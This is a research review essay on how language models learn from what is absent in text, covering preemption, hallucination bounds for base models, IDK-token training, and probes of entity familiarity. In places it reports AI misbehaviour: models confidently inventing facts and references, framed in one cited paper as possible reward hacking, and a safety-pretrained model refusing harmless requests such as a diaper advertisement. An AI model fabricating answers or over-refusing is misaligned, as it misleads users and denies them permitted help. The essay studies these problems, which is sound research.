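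When Wang and colleagues reanalyzed their own models using the gap, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption. The gap had grown even though the errors had become more probable, because the models with the competing uses had also become better at predicting the conventional sentences. They argue that the fine-tuning result of Guo and colleagues has the same weakness, since training on additional conventional sentences makes them more probable whether or not the model learns anything about the alternative.

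Leong and Linzen's invented verb seems to follow the same pattern. As the models were trained on more active sentences containing the verb, test sentences with it scored higher, and after about 1,000 examples their scores matched those of the same sentences with ordinary verbs. The passive drop also grew, so the passive apparently became more probable while falling further behind the active. The models learned that the verb was a normal English word faster than they learned anything against its passive.

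The gap is still useful because it measures the relative probability of the two sentences, which is what matters when a speaker must choose between them to express one meaning. In the invented example, the error's share falls from 1 in 9 to 1 in 21. This is close to Goldberg's idea of preemption, which concerns what people say when they want to express a particular meaning. A learner could avoid an error in practice just by having a much better alternative, without learning that the error is wrong.

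The probability of the error on its own is also an imperfect measure, because it averages over the whole sentence and so changes when the model gets better at predicting names or the verb. The probability the model assigns to what comes right after "Tommy laughed" would be a more direct measure. Measuring the conventional sentence separately could then show whether the error had become less likely, or only less likely relative to the conventional sentence.

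The choice of construction may also explain some of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their model on verbs like "donate", where the competing form lowers the error at the word where the two sentences first differ, while Wang and colleagues studied "laugh", where it doesn't. Wang and colleagues mention that Misra and Kim found signs of preemption in models trained on sentences about transfer, which fits this explanation, but nobody appears to have run the same deletion experiment on both constructions.

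### Checking the comparison with people

Guo and colleagues rely on earlier human studies but get several attributions wrong. They credit the comparison of verbs with and without a competing form to "Winkler et al. (2015)", but the paper listed under that name in their references is about how attention affects judgments of frequency and duration. The design comes from Robenalt and Goldberg, who compared common verbs with rare ones, but Guo and colleagues describe the key variable as the frequency of the competing form.

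They also report that the human preferences for "donate" and similar verbs came from 500 participants. The original paper, *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models* (Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues, 2020), reports 50,136 judgments from 1,011 participants. This mistake doesn't affect the correlations.

The problems are more serious for sentences about moving something into or onto a place, such as "poured the cup with water". Guo and colleagues say the weaker effect in their models matches human results from 2008. But the 2008 study tested verbs like "fall" and "laugh", and Ambridge and colleagues list different studies for verbs like "pour". Guo and colleagues also place "fill" among the verbs without preemption, although "filled water into the cup" is a standard example of an error children have to unlearn. They treat "sprinkle" and "splash" as strongly restricted,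 while Ambridge and colleagues treat both verbs as acceptable in either pattern. The claim that models and people agree on these verbs therefore has little support.

Guo and colleagues summarize other studies accurately. For example, they report that Ambridge and colleagues found entrenchment but not preemption in 2015, and that Samara and colleagues found the opposite with invented languages. Guo and colleagues' strongest comparison with humans, for verbs like "donate" and "give", doesn't depend on the faulty citations.

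### Improbable, unacceptable or merely absent

All these experiments use probability to measure what a model has learned about acceptability, but a sentence can be improbable without being wrong. Most English speakers have probably never heard "defenestrate" in the passive, but they accept Leong and Linzen's example "The editor was defenestrated by the writer". Conversely, "could of gone" is a common mistake in web text, so a good next-token predictor should give it a fair probability.

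*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains when probability is still informative. In their account, a writer starts with a message and usually expresses it correctly, but sometimes makes an error. A sentence's probability therefore depends on how common the message is and whether the wording contains an error.

For example, suppose that writers make an error in 1 percent of cases and that 10 different errors are equally likely. Each faulty version is then about a thousandth as probable as the correct sentence with the same message:

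$$\frac{0.01}{10} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

This ratio is the same for common and rare messages. Researchers can therefore learn about grammar by comparing a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the error. But if one message is 10,000 times as common as another, a faulty sentence with the common message will be 10 times as probable as a correct sentence with the rare one. For example, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". People write about one moon much more often than about several.

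Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in roughly 80 percent of pairs. The models did worse when the researchers pooled all the sentences and calculated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Chance on this measure is 50 percent, and the models never exceeded 75 percent, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency.

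Some linguists, including Evelina Leivada, object to minimal pairs because people can judge a sentence without seeing a corrected version next to it. If probability reveals grammatical knowledge, they argue, there should be a threshold that separates good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold can exist for raw probability. A language model gives every ungrammatical sentence a probability above zero, and because grammatical sentences can be any length, infinitely many of them must have an even lower probability. This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, since people do judge single sentences and raw probability doesn't explain how.

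The sentence about Mia Holdner's birthday cake and the scrambled one about Einstein are both improbable and absent from the corpus, but only the first is good English, so a low probability doesn't distinguish them. It doesn't show that either is absent, because a long sentence that occurs once in a huge corpus can also be very improbable. Leong and Linzen had to search their training text to discover that it contained one of their test sentences, "The journey lasted three days", word for word.

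Language models learn a good deal from what doesn't occur in their training text, but they don't learn that an expression is unattested as a fact they could state. When a continuation repeatedly fails to appear in a context, the model gives it a lower probability there. That probability also depends on how rare the message, the words and the wording are.

### Can a model report its own probabilities?

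Asking a model whether a sentence is acceptable, or whether it expected a certain word, is different from measuring the probabilities it assigns. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two methods in 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. For each of about a thousand minimal pairs, they measured which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. They also asked the model directly, using eight questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

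Both methods usually identified the correct sentence. Song and colleagues found that comparing probabilities worked better for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and asking the model questions worked better for larger ones. But the two methods often chose different sentences, and their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A model's answers could match its probabilities simply because both are correct. To test whether a model has special access to its own probabilities, Song and colleagues compared it with very similar models, such as those with the same design and training data but different random starting points. If a model had this access, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict a similar model's, but they didn't. On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough for a useful test, the correlation between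 answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model.

Judging grammar might be too hard for the models, so Song and colleagues also tried a simpler task. They gave the models the start of a text and asked which of two words continued it better. The texts were Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Nonsense has no right continuation, so a model's answers could follow its probabilities only if it had some access to them. Again, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models.

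All 21 models date from 2024, and Song and colleagues tested them without training them for the task, so failing to find the ability doesn't prove that no model has it. Binder and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned models to predict their own behavior, and found that each model predicted itself better than another model trained on the same facts could. Song and colleagues object that the two models may have differed too much for a fair comparison. Even if Binder and colleagues are right, their models showed the ability clearly only after they were trained for it.

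## Why does a pretrained model guess instead of saying "I don't know"?

Song and colleagues found no sign that models can report their own probabilities. A model could still write "I don't know" in the right places if its training text showed where they are, but when a question in that text has a reply, the reply is almost always an answer. Training on each answer makes the model less likely to abstain in that position.

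### The text as evidence against abstaining

Suppose abstentions follow 1 in every 1,000 questions in a corpus, and answers follow the rest. If a model gives abstention the same probability $a$ after every question, that choice adds an average penalty of

$$-0.001\log a - 0.999\log(1-a)$$

| Probability of abstaining | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0093 |
| 0.001 | 0.0079 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 |
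| 0.5 | 0.693 |

The penalty is lowest when the model gives abstention a probability of 0.001, so training pushes it toward abstaining about as often as the writers did. Each time a token appears in the text, training raises its probability, and the softmax lowers the probability of the tokens that didn't appear.

When the training text gives an answer, the model is penalized more for abstaining than for guessing, even if it doesn't know the answer. Suppose the text asks for a stranger's birthday and then gives a date. If the model had spread a probability of 0.999 evenly over 365 dates, its penalty would be about 5.90. If it had put half its probability on "I don't know" and spread the rest evenly over the dates, its penalty would be about 6.59.

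The rate of one in a thousand is an average, and the probability of abstention can vary with context. A model should give "I don't know" a much higher probability if the person replying has just said they are new to the subject. It may also learn that abstentions are more common after some kinds of question. If people abstain on 1 in 20 questions about private individuals, the model should abstain about 5 percent of the time when asked for Jago Pere's birthday, and name a date the rest of the time. It should abstain even less often after "Jago Pere's birthday is", because people rarely start that sentence without knowing how it ends. These cues help the model predict whether a writer would abstain, which only sometimes matches whether the model itself can answer correctly.

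### From judging answers to producing them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' work published in *Nature* in April 2026, analyzes how often a base model makes things up after learning from a large but finite amount of text. Such a model falls between two extremes that would never state a falsehood, a perfect copy of an error-free source and an untrained program that prints only "I don't know".

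They compare producing a valid response with the easier-looking task of recognizing one. In the recognition task, half the test items are valid responses, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors, drawn at random with equal chances. Any language model can act as the judge. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, it accepts a response when it gives that response a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. For a single question with $|V|$ valid responses, the theorem is

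$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is how often the model produces an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is how often the model judges wrongly. The calibration term, $\delta$, compares the total probability the model gives to the accepted responses with their total probability in the training text.

The proof treats accepted false responses and rejected valid ones separately. Each false response that the model accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. The case of rejected valid responses relies on calibration. A calibrated model must give all the responses it rejects about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The valid ones among them can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, so the rest must go to false ones.

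The question of Jago Pere's birthday has two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. Suppose writers who discuss his birthday always give the date, and a model whose training data doesn't include it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. By the theorem, its error rate is at least $2 \times 0.5 - 2/364$, or 99.5 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

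A model that always abstains on this question makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. The only accepted response is "I don't know", which has a probability of 1 under the model and 0 in the text. The calibration term is therefore 1, and the bound falls below zero. The term measures how much more often the model abstains than the writers did, which is how the model avoids errors.

Pretraining keeps the calibration term small. If the accepted responses had too much total probability, scaling them all down slightly would lower the average penalty, and Kalai and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to miss such a simple improvement. In their 2025 preprint, they stress that making things up is inevitable only for base models.

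### Counting facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues define an Arbitrary Facts model to estimate the error rate over many questions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed set, independently of the other answers. The training text gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", with a fixed probability for each question. Both responses count as valid.

The model will err on questions whose answers it never saw, so its error rate depends on how often those come up. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the record. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20 percent. This is because any of the 100 sightings was equally likely to come last, and the last one adds a new species only if that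 species appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 20 of the 100 sightings.

Birthdays work the same way. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of training examples, $N$. If it is 0.20, about 20 percent of new questions from the same source will call for a date the model has never seen. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

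$$\text{err} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, this becomes

$$0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - \delta \approx 0.18 - \delta$$

A calibrated model would therefore answer at least 18 percent of questions with a false birthday. With only one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8 percent.

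The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* relies on the fact that a trained model can't depend on a birthday that never appears in its training text. We can therefore treat Jago Pere's birthday as if it were drawn at random after training, and no training method can teach the model the result of that draw.

The supplement also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate is close to the minimum, at most about 20.1 percent in this example. It memorizes every date it has seen. On other questions, it abstains exactly as often as the writers do and otherwise picks a date at random. If writers abstain on one question in 1,000, then for every 1,000 questions about unfamiliar people, this learner abstains once, gets about 3 dates right and gets about 996 wrong.

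This learner correctly gives Mia Holdner's birthday after training on one obituary. That is consistent with the theorem, which uses facts that appear once to estimate how many are missing and doesn't require the model to get those particular facts wrong. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training examples, not by the number of distinct facts. If a text gives Einstein's birthday 80 times and 20 other birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 20 percent, although 20 of the 21 facts appear only once. Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, base models should make errors on at least 20 percent of them, which is easy to misread as a share of distinct facts.

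### Would more abstentions in the corpus help?

Kalai and colleagues conclude that even a corpus with no errors and plenty of abstentions wouldn't solve most of the problem. An example shows why they are right and where their conclusion stops applying.

If a training set has 100 million answered questions with a singleton rate of 0.20, and we add 100 million abstentions spread evenly over the same questions, a calibrated learner will abstain half the time, answer correctly 40 percent of the time and err 10 percent of the time. Errors and correct answers both halve because the learner abstains equally often on every question, including those about Einstein, so it is still wrong one time in five when it answers.

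Abstentions would help more if they appeared mainly after questions whose answers the corpus lacks. The theorem allows for this, since an abstention doesn't count as a singleton. But the learner would have to tell from the question whether the corpus has the answer, and the names "Jago Pere" and "Mia Holdner" don't show which person had an obituary. Adding abstentions that reflect what writers didn't know is therefore unlikely to remove most errors. The theorem gives less reason to doubt abstentions that a developer places according to what a particular model doesn't know.

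### Assumptions and objections

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text, one way of writing each fact, and users whose questions follow the same mix as those in the training text. They expect real error rates to be higher where these assumptions fail, though users who ask mostly about celebrities would presumably see fewer errors. The bound also requires many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so the second term alone is 2 and the bound is useless. Because the theory counts every abstention as valid, it doesn't penalize a model for declining even a question about Einstein's birthday.

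The singleton bound applies only to facts that don't follow from a pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls these facts arbitrary, and calls facts that follow from rules systematic. Addition is systematic, so a model can get a sum right even if it has never seen it. Models also make some errors about facts that appear often. They have been known for inventing book and article references, for example, even though references usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store references. They explain mistakes in counting letters similarly, since models read tokens instead of letters.

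Limited storage may be a more general cause of errors. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with too little memory for all its random facts does best by being confident about some false claims, even if its training data is perfect. This could explain errors about Mia Holdner, which the singleton bound does not. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can lack some facts and store others badly.

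*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of errors, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, without separating them experimentally. The reward for guessing comes from later training and from how developers grade models. The theorem about pretraining doesn't depend on that reward, but a finished chatbot's error could come from either cause.

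Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. They use a framework from Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024) that has no questions and treats a statement as true if the source of the text could produce it. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training text, and prove that a model with any innovation will almost certainly make some false statements. The model can spread this probability over many new statements, nearly all of them false, or concentrate it on a few with no way to tell which are true. For example, a model that was certain Jago Pere was born on August 21 would be badly calibrated and still wrong. Repeating an "I don't know" from the training text involves no innovation, so a model can still avoid errors by abstaining.

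The result depends on a strong assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Taken literally, this means the sentence about Mia Holdner's birthday cake is as likely to be true as the scrambled one about Einstein. The proofs still hold if these probabilities vary somewhat, but Das and Srivastava still treat most useful generalization as guessing, so their argument is much more convincing for birthdays than for language as a whole.

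### Testing the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 lists, each giving an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose, so the slope of about one half is consistent with the bound.

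They then fine-tuned small transformer models on invented biographies and found the same upward trend. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some of the examples. In the T5-Small model, repeating 5 percent of the biographies ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40 percent. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent.

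These reductions apply to text that the models wrote freely. A model that strongly favors familiar biographies will write about unfamiliar people less often, but it doesn't choose the subject when a user asks about Jago Pere. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small for specific facts, its accuracy stopped improving after the late repetition and stayed at about the earlier level. The experiments support the link between rare facts and errors, but the repetition doesn't teach a model to abstain. The journal lists the reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", evidently Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory being tested.

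### A token for "I don't know"

If matching the text leads to guessing, a developer can change what the model has to match. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a new token, IDK, to the vocabulary of existing base models and continued pretraining with a modified penalty. When the model's top prediction is correct, training proceeds as usual, with a small extra penalty for any probability on IDK. When it is wrong, part of the target moves from the correct token to IDK. That part is

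$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{max}}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{max}}$ is the highest probability the model gave to any token. Suppose the text says that Mia Holdner's birthday is in April, but the model favors August:

| Probability of "April" | Probability of "August" | Target for "April" | Target for IDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 70% | 30% |
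| 0.08 | 0.09 | 94% | 6% |

IDK never gets more than half of the target probability, so its share never exceeds the correct token's in any single example. But it can still become the most likely token when the model can't tell many examples apart and learns their average. Suppose the model is trained on the birth months of many people it can't tell apart, and IDK gets 30 percent of the target on average. The other 70 percent is divided among twelve months, or about 6 percent each, so the model learns to predict IDK as the most likely token.

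$\lambda$, which Cohen and colleagues call an uncertainty factor, measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the most likely token, rather than how uncertain the model is. It is largest when the model is confidently wrong and close to zero when the model gives every month about the same probability. If a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, training may therefore do little at first to make it predict IDK, although the effect grows if IDK becomes the most likely token.

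They trained Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on a billion tokens from the Pile. They then tested it on factual questions, rewritten as sentences to complete where necessary. Their precision and recall figures work out to these percentages of all questions:

| Test | Correct before | Wrong before | Correct after | Wrong after | IDK after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 52.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
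| Google-RE (facts about people) | 48.1 | 51.9 | 40.6 | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 35.5 | 64.5 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

On TriviaQA, the model gave far fewer wrong answers with no net loss of correct ones. On PopQA, its share of correct answers fell by 15 points from 35.5 percent, a larger drop than the "small decreases in recall" that Cohen and colleagues report overall. Part of the benefit doesn't require retraining. Sampling several answers from the original model and abstaining when they disagreed left 24.1 percent wrong on TriviaQA and 9.3 percent on PopQA, with about as many correct answers.

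The training can also fail. Without the cap and the extra penalty, the model learned to predict IDK almost everywhere. Even with them, the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, lost much of their ability to predict text and only partly recovered it by the end of training. The method also treats every wrong prediction alike, so it rewards IDK even where the next word doesn't depend on a fact. Many words could follow "Mia Holdner's birthday cake leaned slightly toward the", so a model can fail to guess "piano" without being ignorant of any fact. When testing the model on summaries, Cohen and colleagues had to ignore the IDK token because it was likely to appear in longer texts. They suggest restricting the method to factual tokens such as names.

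Even so, this method ties abstention to the model's ignorance much more closely than ordinary text does, because the signal comes from the model's mistakes. The method has to keep adjusting, though, because the same training step that encourages IDK for Mia Holdner's birthday also teaches the model that the answer is April.

### Refusals and missing names in pretraining text

Other developers have kept the usual penalty and changed the training text. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to turn harmful web pages into conversations in which one speaker asks for something dangerous and the other politely refuses and explains why. They included these conversations, along with rewritten versions of less harmful pages, in the pretraining text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

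They measured how often harmful requests succeeded after the model had received safety training and then ordinary fine-tuning on math problems, which tends to weaken safety training. With unaltered web text, 38.8 percent succeeded. With only the safest pages, the figure rose to 43.8 percent, perhaps because the model had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6 percent, and adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent. So text that shows a speaker declining can affect a model's behavior even after later training.

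*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) had similar success by adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, the base model's rate of harmful completions fell from 9.89 percent to 2.92 percent, and to 1.01 percent in another version.

Both projects teach safety refusals, which a developer can write by looking at the requests alone. But a developer can't tell from a question about Mia Holdner's birthday whether a model that hasn't been trained yet will know the answer. Even safety refusals are hard to get exactly right. Maini and colleagues found no increase in unnecessary refusals on 300 harmless requests, but *Beyond Safe Data* reports that their model refused to help with a diaper advertisement and objected to using a Shakespearean style for a trip to Japan.

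Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took nearly the opposite approach and removed facts from the text. They replaced most names of people, places and organizations with numbered placeholders, so the model could learn how sentences about birthdays work without learning when anyone's birthday is. The resulting model could recall almost no facts from memory. When given passages from Wikipedia, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way abstained on 19 percent of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 11 percent for a model trained on the original text. It also scored higher, at 44.9 percent compared with 35.7 percent.

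This model depends on the passages, so its abstentions reflect evidence missing from them. That is useful for a system that looks things up, and because the model has very little to remember, there is little need to find out what it remembers. But this doesn't help a model decide whether to trust its memory of an obituary. The models were also fine-tuned on each test, so pretraining alone may not have produced the abstentions.

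Of these experiments, only the one with the IDK token depends on what the model being trained doesn't know. An obvious way to do this with ordinary text would be to find the questions a partly trained model gets wrong and add "I don't know" after similar questions for the rest of pretraining. No one seems to have published a test of this at scale.

### A competitor for the guess

The following comparison between guessing and preemption in child language is an untested analogy that none of these papers makes. If "I don't know" often appeared where a reader expected a date, it would compete with a false birthday just as "Mom made the baby laugh" competes with "Mom laughed the baby". It would also take probability from all 365 dates at once, as the IDK token does. An "I don't know" in another context, such as "I don't know why she left", has almost no effect on the guess.

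In existing text, preemption discourages abstention. Where "I don't know" could have followed a question, the text nearly always gives an answer, and this counts as evidence against "I don't know". The analogy is also limited, because the goal is to make abstention depend on what the model has learned, not to stop the model from ever answering with a date.

People might not be misled by such text. Boyd and Goldberg's participants didn't treat "The hamster that's ablim and proud of itself" as evidence about "ablim", because the speaker had no other way to say it. Similarly, someone who replies "April 1" to a question about Mia Holdner knew the date and had no reason to abstain, so the reply is poor evidence about what to write when one doesn't know. The pretraining penalty doesn't account for this, because it depends only on the probability the model gave to the next token.

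## Does a model carry an internal signal that it lacks an answer?

Ordinary text doesn't show a model when to abstain. Post-training could teach abstention more easily if the model's internal state already differed between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Researchers have found such a difference, even in base models, but they disagree about how much it influences what a finished chatbot writes.

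As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers updates a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a named person exists, from the numbers at one layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary it has learned. Steering means adding some amount of a pattern to the numbers while the model runs, to see how its output changes.

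### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence in *Do I Know This Entity?*, a study of Google's open model Gemma 2. They had the base model complete facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They then searched for features active on one group of names but not the other across all four types. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

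The base model had no training in abstention, but Google had fine-tuned the chat version partly on examples that encourage it. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version with the features they had found in the base model. With the unknown-name feature, it abstained on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also on a question about a famous basketball player. With the known-name feature, it abstained slightly less often, and it made up an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed a mechanism learned in pretraining. They found similar but weaker effects in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

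They also looked in two chat models for features that differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out abstentions. The best feature in the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer and a randomly chosen right one in the correct order 73 percent of the time. In ordinary web text, the same feature responds to sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". So although pretraining text rarely shows anyone declining to answer, it often includes statements that something is unknown, and a model can learn to represent that.

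### A default that familiarity switches off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the features that led to the first word of a reply in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seemed to be active by default. Features for familiar names and topics suppressed this group. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the group stayed active, and Haiku apologized and said it had no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the familiarity features were active and Haiku answered "Basketball". Boosting those features during the Batkin question made Haiku name a sport for him too.

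This account also explains some wrong answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the familiarity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku abstained. But the interventions generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Boosting the "unknown name" features also wasn't enough to make Haiku abstain about Jordan. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

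A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, looked for the same default in a base model and didn't find it. After "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model's most likely next word was "golf", at 12.1 percent. A guess like this is what pretraining should produce. The comparison with Haiku isn't exact, because the base model was given a sentence to complete, while Haiku was asked a question in a chat.

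The post also reports that "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 percent when the author added features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. This is weak evidence about familiarity, because some of these 4,697 features presumably represent basketball.

### Does steering show what normally happens?

Ferrando and colleagues steered with changes about twice the overall size of the model's own activations at that point. Changes that large could cause abstention in ways that never occur in normal use, for example by triggering a general tendency to decline. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) concludes that abstentions and safety refusals share an internal commitment to decline and become distinct only in the last layers.

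In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) replicated the steering result, raising abstention on unknown names from 33 to 79 percent. But when they set the unknown-name feature to a high value within its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

They then matched 148 questions about known names with 148 similar questions about unknown ones. The chat model abstained on 41 more of the unknown-name questions. They copied each feature's value from the unknown-name question into its known-name partner. If a feature caused the difference, this should have produced about 41 more abstentions on the known-name questions. The unknown-name feature produced a net increase of 5, and the known-name feature produced a net increase of 2. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

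Che and Li got larger effects with a broader pattern, the average difference between a model's internal numbers for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this pattern into questions about known names reproduced 89 percent of the difference in abstention, but removing it from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7 percent, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma 2, the figures were 27 and 61 percent. Familiarity therefore seems to affect abstention, but the two features Ferrando and colleagues found account for little of the effect.

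*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper separation in the same small Gemma model. A probe distinguished real things from invented ones, such as the country "Norlandia", without error. Yet steering the model with the average difference between the two groups made it abstain less often and invent more. The probe could have relied on spelling alone, because a name like "Norlandia" looks made up, although another detector in the paper also separated obscure real names from common ones.

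Galeone and colleagues also argue that the gap between detecting invented names and abstaining arises in pretraining. Their evidence is that the angle between their detection and refusal patterns is almost the same in the base and chat models. But they built both patterns from the model's output weights for hand-picked words such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot", so the similar angles may show only that fine-tuning barely changed those weights.

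*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can carry the signal without acting on it. The study tested twelve chat models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. Probes could separate real from invented names in every model family, but only Gemma-4-12B abstained without steering. The largest Qwen3 model confidently invented answers to questions about obscure Polish names. In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a familiarity pattern raised abstention on well-known names from 24 to 100 percent and lowered it on unknown names from 73 percent to zero.

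The study also suggests that familiarity comes from exposure during training. In the largest model of the Polish Bielik family, the probe's score rose with the number of times people had viewed the name's Polish Wikipedia page, with a correlation of 0.57. In Qwen3 and Gemma-4, the correlation was at most 0.11. It was 0.28 and 0.36 in two models that developers had adapted with further pretraining on Polish text, compared with 0.10 and 0.19 in the models they started from. More exposure to Polish text probably made the score follow page views more closely, although the adapted models had also gone through instruction tuning.

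### A signal in the model or in the question?

A probe can seem to detect ignorance when it is only detecting features of the question. If a model fails mostly on questions about 2025, a probe that picks up "2025" will predict its failures well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) checks for this by comparing probes with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words and topic. The 784 test questions included 153 about obscure older facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars.

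In Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, the probe predicted whether an answer would be correct only about 2 points better than the best of these classifiers. On the obscure older facts, it did slightly worse than they did. It was more useful for predicting whether the model would abstain or give a wrong answer, with an advantage of 7 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16 points in Gemma 2.

All 147 of the Qwen model's abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. On the 296 older questions, it gave 156 wrong answers and never abstained. It seems to have learned to abstain when a question looks like it is about something recent. That rule wouldn't help with a question about Jago Pere's birthday, because his birthday is in the past, like Einstein's.

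Steering also had a limited effect on abstention. Strong enough steering made the Qwen model begin nearly every reply the way it begins an abstention, typically with "As", but only about a third of these replies were abstentions. The rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its internal state, worked just as well.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe predicted correctness on two trivia datasets 21 to 25 points better than predictions based on the question alone. Kazei points out that Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included a stage that created abstentions for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly. Nothing similar appears in the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma. Evidence from one model family isn't enough to establish that this training caused the stronger signal, but post-training may well create some of the internal information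 that researchers later find in chat models.

### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model leans toward answering just before it writes its first token. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that typically begin an abstention and all the others. The commit-abstain margin is the highest score among the other tokens minus the highest score among the abstention tokens:

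$$\Delta = \max_{\text{other}} z - \max_{\text{abstain}} z$$

The margin is positive when a model favors answering and negative when it favors abstaining. On one unanswerable question, a Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 ($e^{3.25}$) times as probable as the best abstention token. In 97.6 percent of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain.

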